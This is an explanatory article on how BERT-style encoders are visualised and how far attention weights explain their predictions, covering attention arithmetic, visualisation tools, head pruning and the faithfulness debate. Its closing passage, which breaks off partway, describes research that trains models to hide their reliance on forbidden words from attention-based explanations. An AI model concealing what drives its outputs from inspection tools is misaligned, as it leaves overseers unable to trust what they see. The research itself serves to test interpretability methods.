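# Visualising the Internal Representations of BERT-Style Encoder Language Models

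## What is there to see inside a BERT-style encoder?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. It takes in a whole text at once, turns each word or piece of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) and recalculates those vectors layer by layer. A small classifier can then use the vectors to decide, for example, whether a review is favourable or whether two sentences contradict each other. BERT does not generate text, unlike the models behind chatbots. RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and ModernBERT follow the same design, and researchers call the whole family encoders.

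Anyone who runs a BERT-style encoder can save every number it calculates, but one short sentence produces several hundred thousand numbers, and none of them is labelled. Visualisation methods differ mainly in which numbers they keep and how they make them readable.

### One film review, start to finish

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into units, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. The course page *Exploring BERT Attention* prints the 13 tokens for the review "The movie was surprisingly good, I really enjoyed it!" They are nine lower-case words, a comma, an exclamation mark, and the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. Each of the nine words is common enough to have its own entry, but the tokenizer would split a rarer word into pieces.

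BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang et al., 2018), has 110 million parameters and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The first vector for "good" is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word, one for the sixth position in the text, and one for the first segment (BERT can also take two texts at a time). This sum doesn't depend on the neighbouring words, so "good" in the sixth position would start with the same numbers in a review that called the film "not good".

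Each of the 12 layers adds context by mixing information between tokens, in a step called attention, and then processes each token separately. This produces a new vector of 768 numbers for every token, called its hidden state. After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes only one of the 13 vectors, C, from the [CLS] position, and calculates softmax(CWᵀ). W is a table with one row of 768 weights per label, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With invented scores of 2.1 for "positive" and −1.4 for "negative", softmax would give the positive label 97%.

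This calculation does not use the final vectors of the words themselves. Whatever "good" and "enjoyed" contribute to the prediction has to reach the [CLS] position through attention in one of the layers, which is a large part of why researchers began to visualise attention.

### Attention, with numbers

BERT took its attention step from the transformer, a network design for machine translation by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. An attention unit, or head, multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first draws on the second. The value is the content that then flows. For all tokens together the formula is

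softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. In BERT-base d is 64, because 12 heads share the 768 numbers.

Suppose that d is only 4, the text has three tokens ("movie", "surprisingly" and "good"), and the query for "good" is (2, 0, 1, 1). All the numbers here are invented.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax |
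|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |
| surprisingly | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| good | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |

The third column is calculated by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding the products. Softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score (7.39, 20.09 and 2.72) and divides each result by their total. The three resulting weights are one row of the attention matrix, and a heat map of this head would show them as three cells, the middle one darkest. With the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output for "good" is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.76). Attention heat maps usually show only the weights.

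Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming more extreme as the query and key vectors gain more entries. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Without the division, a large d would lead softmax to give nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then stall, because the gradients (which indicate how to change the parameters) become extremely small.

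Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention pattern. The model joins their outputs, of 64 numbers each, into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the token's previous vector. A normalisation step then brings the sum to a standard scale. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a layer amends a token's vector rather than replacing it, so it makes sense to follow "good" from layer to layer. By the middle of the network, however, the vector at that position also holds a good deal of information from other words, so the label "good" on a plot identifies the vector's position in the text but does not fully describe its contents.

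The second half of the layer, the feed-forward step, works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 768, again with a residual connection and normalisation. Attention pictures don't show this step because no information passes between tokens.

### Two rounds of training

All these matrices start out random. In the first round of training, called pre-training, Google trained BERT on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, with no human labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues used this mix because the mask token never occurs in later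 use, so training the model to predict only at mask tokens would create a mismatch between pre-training and that use. BERT was also trained on a second task, which was to predict from the [CLS] vector whether the second of two passages really followed the first, as it did in half of the cases.

Next, fine-tuning adds the classifier's table W, the only new part, and continues training on labelled examples of one task, adjusting every parameter of the model. SST-2, a standard test of sentiment in sentences from film reviews, has about 67,000 labelled examples. BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy on it, and the fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

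There are therefore two models to visualise, the pretrained encoder and its fine-tuned version. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, since until then only the next-passage task has shaped it. A plot of reviews using [CLS] vectors from a pretrained BERT shows little about how a sentiment classifier built on it would arrange the same reviews.

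### How encoders differ from models that write

A decoder, the kind of transformer that writes text, has nearly the same parts. Because it has to predict the next word, it must not use words to the right, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the three-token example, the row for "good" would stay the same because both other tokens come before it, while the row for "movie" would become 1, 0, 0. A [CLS] token at the front of a decoder's input could draw only on itself, so it would be useless to a classifier. In an encoder, by contrast, the hidden state of "movie" can contain information about "enjoyed" from the first layer on.

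For years it was hard to tell how much this matters for accuracy, because the available encoders and decoders also differed in size, data and training recipe. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in attention pattern and training task. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. Further training did not close the gap. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder was trained on a further 50 billion tokens with the masked-word task.

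Encoders have changed too. ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues presented in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), accepts 8,192 tokens where BERT stops at 512. Its base version has 22 layers and 149 million parameters, and its training data came to 2 trillion tokens, including program code. In a retest by Weller and colleagues it scored 96.0% on SST-2 against 93.1% for BERT-base. Several of its design changes affect what an inspection can find:

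- Only every third layer lets each token draw on the whole text. In the other layers a token draws on a window of 128 tokens around it. A blank area in an attention picture of a long document may therefore come from the design and not from anything the model learned. (For the 13-token review the window makes no difference.)
- Position no longer enters through the input vector. ModernBERT rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on where the token stands, so the starting vector of "good" is the same in every position.
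- Warner and colleagues dropped the next-passage task and raised the masking rate to 30%. Before fine-tuning, then, the [CLS] vector has had no task of its own at all.
- The feed-forward step uses a gated function, GeGLU, in which one set of numbers scales another. What counts as a single neuron is less obvious there than in BERT.

BERT-style encoders are still widely used. Weller and colleagues report that BERT-base alone was downloaded 90 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, though they also note that decoders, which are generally larger, now top leaderboards that encoders used to lead. People still use encoders mostly because they are cheap to run. Encoders process large collections of documents for search engines and for systems that retrieve passages for a chatbot to use, and they filter toxic prompts before a larger model receives them.

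A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an encoder has good reason to ask how the model reached it. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six encoders to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. The best, ModernBERT, was 72% accurate on held-out cases from the same source as its training data, but 55% accurate on data from a second source without further training.

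### What there is to inspect

Four kinds of object are available. The counts below are for the 13-token review in BERT-base with two labels.

| Object | How many numbers | Usual view |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 12 layers × 12 heads × 13 × 13 = 24,336 | Heat map, or lines between words |
| Hidden states | 13 sets × 13 tokens × 768 = 129,792 | Two-dimensional map, or a probe that predicts a property from them |
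| Single neurons | 12 layers × 13 tokens × 3,072 = 479,232 | List of the texts that activate a neuron most |
| Classifier output | 2 | Score for each word, from how the output responds to it |

You can get each of the first two with one setting. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a page in the documentation of its software library, the program returns attention weights for every layer and head, and hidden states for every layer plus the initial vectors, which is why the table has 13 sets of hidden states for 12 layers. The model does not contain word scores, so a method has to calculate them, and two methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

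"Neuron" has several meanings in this literature, so a claim about "a neuron in BERT" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one is meant. The table counts the feed-forward units as neurons. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, uses the word for the 64 entries of a query or key vector, and his tool colours each entry to show how it raises or lowers an attention weight. Mamalakis and colleagues use it for the units of a layer's output.

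Views can also combine objects. *Sentiment Analysis with Transformers*, an online demonstration from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), gives every token a positive and a negative score at each layer and plots its path between the two. The plot is easy to follow, but it applies a sentiment scale to tokens in the middle layers, whereas in BERT's standard design the classifier learns only from the final [CLS] vector.

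### What an explanation can be about, and whether it is true

A heat map of the film review describes one prediction. However clear it is, it cannot support a general claim about the model, such as "this head links adjectives to the nouns they describe". That claim needs evidence from many texts, including some where the pattern should be absent. Equally, a head may follow a pattern in most texts but play no part in the verdict on this review. The Alzheimer's work needs both kinds of explanation, because a clinician wants to know what drove the result for one patient and a researcher wants patterns that hold across the group.

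Whether an explanation is true of the model is a separate question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was right.

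Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose highlights help users even though they have no connection to how the model reached its answers. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation when it is wrong. On the film review, it might mark "movie" and "enjoyed" after a correct verdict, and the comma after a wrong one. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. They would make better decisions with the system than without it, so it would succeed in a user study.

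The example shows that asking people whether a heat map looks right does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who consults a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

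Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Mamalakis and colleagues found that standard scoring methods disagree with one another, and they trained another network to produce explanations that are sparse, stable under small changes to the input, and close to a weighted average of six methods. These properties are useful, but all six methods can share a mistake, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

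Intervening on the input gives better evidence. If a heat map puts most of the weight on "good" and "enjoyed", researchers can delete those words and measure whether the prediction changes, then delete the lowest-scoring words and check that it does not. This test assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It is plainly false for "not good". They expect every method to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but still mislead about question answering.

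## What do pictures of attention weights show?

Attention pictures show attention matrices, which have a row for each token that attends to others and a column for each token it can attend to. BertViz, a free tool, draws them at three scales. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) demonstrates it on BERT with the sentence pair "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". Including one [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens, the pair has 15 tokens, so each head has 225 attention weights and the whole model has 32,400.

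### Reading BertViz

The attention-head view lists the 15 tokens in two columns and joins them with lines. A line from "sat" on the left to "cat" on the right means that "sat" draws on "cat" in this head, and a heavier line means a larger weight. Content therefore moves from right to left, which is easy to misread. Colours distinguish the heads when a user displays several at once. A user can also select the lines of a single token, or only those from the first sentence to the second. Vig shows one head in which the tokens draw on their own sentence and another in which they draw on the other sentence.

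The model view shows all 144 heads as thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to read the words, but the shapes are visible. Heads that connect the two cat sentences, such as head 0 in layer 3, have a cross-hatched shape. (BertViz counts from 0, so this is the first head of the fourth layer.) Vig suggests starting with such heads if the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

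The neuron view shows how one head computes the weights for a selected token. From left to right, it displays the token's query, the key of every token, the entry-by-entry products of the query and each key, their sums, and the weights after softmax. The products are the useful addition because they show which entries make the weights differ. In an invented example, "good" in the film review has the query (2, 0, 1, 1). Its products are (2, 0, 1, 1) with the key of "movie", (4, 0, 1, 1) with "surprisingly" and (0, 0, 1, 1) with "good" itself. Only the first entry changes, so it accounts for all the differences between the weights. Vig found a similar pattern in one head of GPT-2, a decoder, where the weights decrease with distance and a few of the 64 entries appear to produce most of the decrease. The queries in that head are nearly identical for every word, which suggests that it responds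 to position and hardly at all to content.

All three views show one input at a time, so a pattern in the cat sentences, or in the GPT-2 example Vig uses to look for gender bias, only suggests a hypothesis about how the head behaves on other inputs.

### Tools that add context

An attention line from "sat" to "cat" doesn't show what the hidden state of "cat" contains by that layer. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann built exBERT to fill this gap (*EXBERT*, 2019). The tool searches a reference text for the 50 tokens whose hidden states are most similar to that of a chosen token. The reference text is labelled with parts of speech and grammatical roles, so the tool can count how often each label appears among the matches.

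Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for words with similar representations. At layer 1 the matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the". Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and verbs dominated from layer 6. Their tool can also search by a head's output. One head attended to the next word in all 50 matches, so its attention picture is a plain diagonal. A search from "of" using this head's output found other prepositions, often followed by a possessive. The picture shows which words a head draws on, and a head with a very simple picture can still produce informative output.

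Some of their other results are weaker. They report that two heads in one layer together pick out direct objects, but they found this pair by trying combinations of the layer's 12 heads on a single sentence, and there are 4,095 possible combinations.

*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The tool starts from [CLS] in the last layer, because the classifier reads that token's vector, and collects every token to which [CLS] gives more than a chosen weight in at least one head. It repeats the step for each collected token, one layer further back, until it reaches the first layer. It draws the result as rings around [CLS], with turquoise for heads that pass the threshold only in the pre-trained model, purple for those that pass only in the fine-tuned model and orange for those that pass in both. In a pair of sentences that do not paraphrase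 each other, the fine-tuned model, unlike the pre-trained one, drew on the words that distinguished the two. In a question-and-answer pair, the answer "more than 50%" drew on "what" one layer back and on the rest of the question in earlier layers.

These are selected examples, and DeRose and colleagues concede that the tool has no good way to summarise many texts. The rings also omit the residual connection, so a token can disappear from the drawing while its content still passes to later layers. Three language researchers and seven crowd workers tried the tool and mostly found it helpful, though one researcher called the central view rather complex.

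### AttentionViz: queries and keys in one map

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is designed to show how a head behaves across many sentences at once. It plots every token twice, once as a query and once as a key, which gives about 10,000 points per head for 200 sentences. Ideally, each query would lie close to the keys it weights most. However, attention depends on the dot product, while a scatter plot shows distance, and the two can rank keys differently when vectors differ in length. In some heads, the queries and keys also form two separate clouds.

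Yeh and colleagues therefore adjust the vectors in two ways that leave every attention weight unchanged. First, they add the same vector v to all keys, chosen so that the two clouds share a centre. Because

q · (k + v) = q · k + q · v,

every score for a given query rises by the same amount, and softmax ignores a shift that all scores share. In the film-review example, adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to the three keys changes the scaled scores from 2, 3 and 1 to 3, 4 and 2, and the weights stay at 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Second, they multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by it. The dot products remain the same, since (cq) · (k/c) = q · k. They choose the c for which distance tracks the dot product best, with extra emphasis on pairs that lie close together.

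After this, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 across BERT's heads (−1 would be perfect) and −0.792 for GPT-2. Closeness is therefore a good proxy for attention in BERT, but tokens from different sentences can be neighbours on the map even though no attention passes between them. The tool also still has to reduce 64 dimensions to two or three, which distorts distances. One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed liked the shapes but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

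Several heads in layer 3 form spirals, and in the one that Yeh and colleagues examined, each token attends to the next. Small, tight clumps also indicate attention by position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word. Yeh and colleagues checked such readings against line diagrams of individual sentences, a sensible check for any map of this kind.

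### Recurring patterns, and a test for grammar

How common each pattern is takes counting. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, labelled about 400 heat maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect). They then applied it to versions of BERT-base fine-tuned on seven tasks, with up to 1,000 examples per task. They distinguish five types:

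| Type | Heat map | Lines in BertViz | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or two dark columns | Converge on one or two tokens | Weight on [CLS] or [SEP] |
| Diagonal | Dark diagonal | Parallel | Previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | Both | Both | A mixture |
| Block | Dark squares | Stay within each sentence | Inputs with two sentences |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed shape | Change with the text | Possibly grammar or meaning |

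The heterogeneous type ranged from 32% of the maps in a paraphrase task to 61% in a task on duplicate questions. Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. The dark columns belonged almost entirely to [CLS] and [SEP], although the researchers had expected some to belong to nouns, verbs or negations. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects, they found only heads with a diagonal pattern. Verbs and their subjects are often adjacent in English, so a head that always draws on the neighbouring word will look like one that captures grammar.

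Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, dealt with this problem by comparing attention heads with a baseline that used only position. On 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, they first found four heads that put more than half of their weight on the previous token and five that did so for the next token. They then took newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical links, and counted how often the word with the most weight was the correct partner. The baseline chose the word at a fixed offset, for example always the next word.

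| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to noun | the → mat | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | it → enjoyed | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | on → mat | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to verb | cat → sat | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | film → review | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

A picture of a head that gets 70% of noun pairs right would look convincing, but the baseline column shows that the head does no better than always choosing the next word. The heads for articles and direct objects do far better than any fixed offset, and I don't see how reporting the best of 144 heads, as Clark and colleagues do, could explain gaps of over 40 points.

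 No single head handles grammar as a whole, however.

Clark and colleagues also built a simple parser that combined the weights of all 144 heads with standard word vectors. It found the right grammatical partner for 77% of words, compared with 58% using only word vectors and the distances between words, and 30% when most of BERT's parameters were random. On the harder task of finding the earlier phrase that a pronoun or noun refers to, the best single head scored 65%. Choosing the nearest candidate scored 27%, and a small set of hand-written rules scored 69%.

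### Why so much weight falls on [SEP]

In a picture of the cat sentences, most lines in the middle layers would probably run to the two [SEP] tokens. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Their passages were mostly 128 tokens long, so an even split would have given the two [SEP] tokens 1/64 of the weight.

[SEP] puts over 90% of its weight on itself and the other [SEP], so it draws too little on other words to be gathering a summary of the sentence for other tokens to use. Clark and colleagues propose that weight on [SEP] works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. Each row of weights adds up to 1, so a head with nothing to do for a word must still put the weight somewhere, and [SEP] is a harmless place for it. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly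 put their weight on [SEP].

A head that attends to [SEP] still adds something based on the value vector of [SEP] to the token, so the idea that it does nothing requires that this addition make little difference. Clark and colleagues tested this by calculating how much BERT's error at predicting masked words would respond to a slight change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where weight on [SEP] becomes high, slightly changing that weight would have very little effect on the error. This supports the no-op reading, although a test of slight changes cannot show what would happen if [SEP] were absent.

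Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the first token of a sentence in GPT-2 receives 57% of the attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. That token is usually an ordinary word, so this pattern seems to come from how attention works rather than from anything special about separators. Vig had suggested giving GPT-2 a dedicated position to receive this attention, mainly to make the model's attention easier to interpret.

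Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. In the last layer, [CLS] attends most to [SEP] in four of the seven tasks that Kovaleva and colleagues studied, including film-review sentiment, and to punctuation in the other three. Many people therefore hide the special tokens, and AttentionViz then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Rescaling can make a small weight look large. If a head puts 95% of its weight on [SEP], 4% on "good" and 1% on everything else, "good" will appear with 80% after rescaling.

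### Switching heads off

To find out whether the model uses a head's pattern, Kovaleva and colleagues replaced the head's weights with equal ones, which would be 1/15 each for the cat sentences. They had earlier found two heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" gave a high weight to "he". Equalising either head's weights did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks. Two other heads did matter for judging how similar two sentences are and whether one follows from the other. These heads gave high weights to words that occur in both sentences, so their patterns were consistent with the test results.

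Some heads seemed to do harm. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised scores by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the task, and flattening the whole first layer raised the score on one task by 3.2 points. Part of this may be luck, since the largest of 144 changes on a small validation set will often look like an improvement. But in two tasks switching off a random head also helped on average, and choosing the best result cannot explain that gain.

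A head with equal weights still affects the model, though. If it had attended mostly to [SEP], it now adds an average of all the words. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the head's output with zeros instead. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, removing a single head usually made little difference. They also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. The largest loss in accuracy was 0.96 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant at the 1% level.

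Removing heads throughout the model is a harder test, because one head may compensate for the loss of another. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to switching them off, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. They could remove about 40% of the heads (58 of 144) without a noticeable loss in accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed more. Whether a head is unnecessary therefore depends on which other heads remain.

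A head shown in a heat map may therefore be one that the task does not need. The head for direct objects that Clark and colleagues found can still be evidence of what pre-training teaches, even if a particular classifier ignores it. Researchers dispute whether a heat map can be read as the reason for a prediction, and this finding does not support that reading.

### Newer encoders

Much of the evidence on attention patterns still concerns the original BERT. Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, use BERT-base to estimate how complex a text's meaning is. Their score combines how little weight tokens give themselves, how much they give [CLS], and how much the heads differ. Given one sentence from a technical Wikipedia article and one from a children's story, it ranked the technical one higher in 78.5% of pairs. It beat the best rival measure by 12.7 points when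 word lengths were matched, but ordinary readability formulas did better without matching. The score may be useful, but its interpretation is less certain, because Khovansky and Mukhanov take weight on [CLS] as a sign that meaning emerges at the sentence level, whereas Clark and colleagues found that heads in early layers routinely put weight on [CLS].

Attention maps from ModernBERT need to be read differently because most of its layers are local. In these layers, each token can attend only to a 128-token window, about 64 positions to either side, and everything outside it gets a weight of exactly zero. In a 1,000-token document, nonzero weights can fill only about 13% of a local layer's heat map, in a band along the diagonal. Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier might well label every local head "diagonal", whatever the head had learned.

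Two words can influence each other even when the cell for that pair is blank. Information can pass between them in a global layer, or through several local layers in steps of up to 64 positions. The same colour can also mean different things in different layers. In a 1,000-token document, a weight of 0.05 is about 6 times an even share in a local layer, but 50 times an even share in a global layer.

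The window also affects the no-op, because in a local layer a word at the start of a long document cannot attend to a [SEP] at the end. If the head's function does not apply to that word, the weight has to go to some nearby token, and the BERT studies do not show which. A dark cell on an ordinary word in a local layer could therefore be a no-op, like the weight on [SEP] in BERT. Changing that weight and measuring the effect on the output, as Clark and colleagues did for [SEP], would help to show whether it is.

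## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Suppose that BERT rates the film review as positive, and that in the last layer [CLS] gives its largest attention weight to "good". Many people would conclude that "good" was an important reason for the verdict. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The hidden state at the position of "good" still stands for the word "good".
- The weight measures how much that position passes on.
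- No other set of weights would have led to the same output.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about these premises concerned recurrent networks, not BERT. The networks studied read a text word by word in both directions and keep a running summary, so the hidden state of each word also reflects its neighbours. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, with one weight per word, and the classifier uses that average.

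Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the change in the output after deleting the word, and the gradient, which estimates the effect of a slight change to the word's input. On sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between weights and gradients was about 0.4, meaning the two rankings order roughly 70% of word pairs the same way. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was only about 0.1. In a simpler network that doesn't mix neighbouring words into the hidden states, the correlations rose to 0.69 for the reviews and 0.65 for the posts. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that mixing caused the low correlations, which casts doubt on the first premise.

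Gradients are an imperfect standard for comparison, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six scoring methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Jain and Wallace do not treat either gradients or deletions as the truth, but they found that the two usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

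Their other test addressed the third premise. They kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". Moving the weight to words such as "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence and changing the weights did change the output.

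Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. A classifier with two labels also reduces a review of 179 words (the average in one dataset) to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation of a prediction among others.

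They also tested whether the networks needed attention. With equal weights for all words, the F1 score on business and world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. We learn little from alternative weights on such a dataset, because almost any weights would work. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights mattered there. Even so, retraining the same network from different random starting values produced quite different weights for patients without diabetes.

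In a further test, they gave the weights to a simple network that handles each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
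| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a recurrent network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

For the last row, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to imitate the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. On full film reviews it was as accurate as the original, which confirms that a real model can make the same predictions with very different weights. But the simple network performed much worse with those weights than with the original ones, except on the anaemia notes, where the two sets of weights were more alike.

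This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that carry information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about why the network made a particular prediction, since weights can be useful to a second model without being faithful to the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that researchers who want the one faithful explanation should hesitate to rely on attention weights. Much of the remaining disagreement between the two papers is over whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible.

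BERT has to be tested separately because it has 144 attention heads, while these networks had only one attention step, and because its residual connections carry information past all the heads.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, examined the third premise for BERT mathematically. As an invented example, suppose that each value vector has one entry, which is 1 for "movie", 2 for "surprisingly" and 3 for "good". Weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 give an output of 2.0, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. A heat map would show "surprisingly" as the darkest cell in the first case and the palest in the second.

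A head in BERT-base outputs 64 numbers, and its attention weights must also add up to 1, which makes 65 conditions on the weights. If the text has more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than conditions, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. Softmax makes every weight positive, which leaves room to shift them unless nearly all the weight is on one token. At BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the head's output.

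To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into two parts. One part cancels out when it multiplies the values, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers still give 2.0, but they don't add up to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

Effective and ordinary attention differed more on longer Wikipedia passages. The large peak of attention on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which fits the idea that weight on [SEP] has no effect. In one passage about the children of soldiers, removing the cancelling part also revealed a link in one head between "make" and a "them" 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues warn against generalising from that example.

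The model computes its output from the original attention weights, though readers can easily mistake effective attention for the weights it used. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that give the same output, and it mainly serves to remove differences that have no effect on that output. In short texts such as the 13-token review, there are normally no directions in which the weights can vary without changing the output, so effective and ordinary attention are identical.

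*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof leaves out how a head calculates its weights from queries and keys. The proof may therefore allow alternative weights that no queries and keys of the available length could produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to weights set by hand.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, explain that a faithful explanation should support a claim of the form "if this weight had been different, the prediction would have been different", which fails if very different weights lead to the same prediction. They propose a variant, efficient attention, whose weights always add up to 1, and they claim to prove that none can be negative. The proof cannot be right, because with the values 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives 0.82,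 0.33 and −0.15. Their experiments reuse the 2019 set-up, so they add little evidence about BERT.

The prediction may not determine a head's attention weights, even when the head's output does. The classifier reduces the 768 numbers in the [CLS] vector to two, so many different [CLS] vectors give the same prediction. For a short review, the third premise can therefore hold for a single head but fail for the whole model.

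### Hiding a word from the attention picture

The second premise can fail because value vectors differ in size. A weight of 0.05 on a value vector of size 40 contributes 2, while a weight of 0.90 on one of size 1 contributes 0.9. Some methods therefore correct each weight for the size of its value vector.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to exploit this kind of gap. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

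−λ log(1 − w)

where w is the total weight on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when w is zero and grows without limit as w approaches 1. The model can keep it low either by ignoring the forbidden words or by using them in a way that the weights don't show.

For BERT, they penalised the weight that [CLS] gives to forbidden words. They also blocked attention between forbidden and allowed words in every layer, so that an allowed word's representation could not take in information from a forbidden one. In one task, each input was a sentence from a film review followed by a neutral sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review sentence was forbidden. The percentages below are for the head that gave the forbidden words the most weight.

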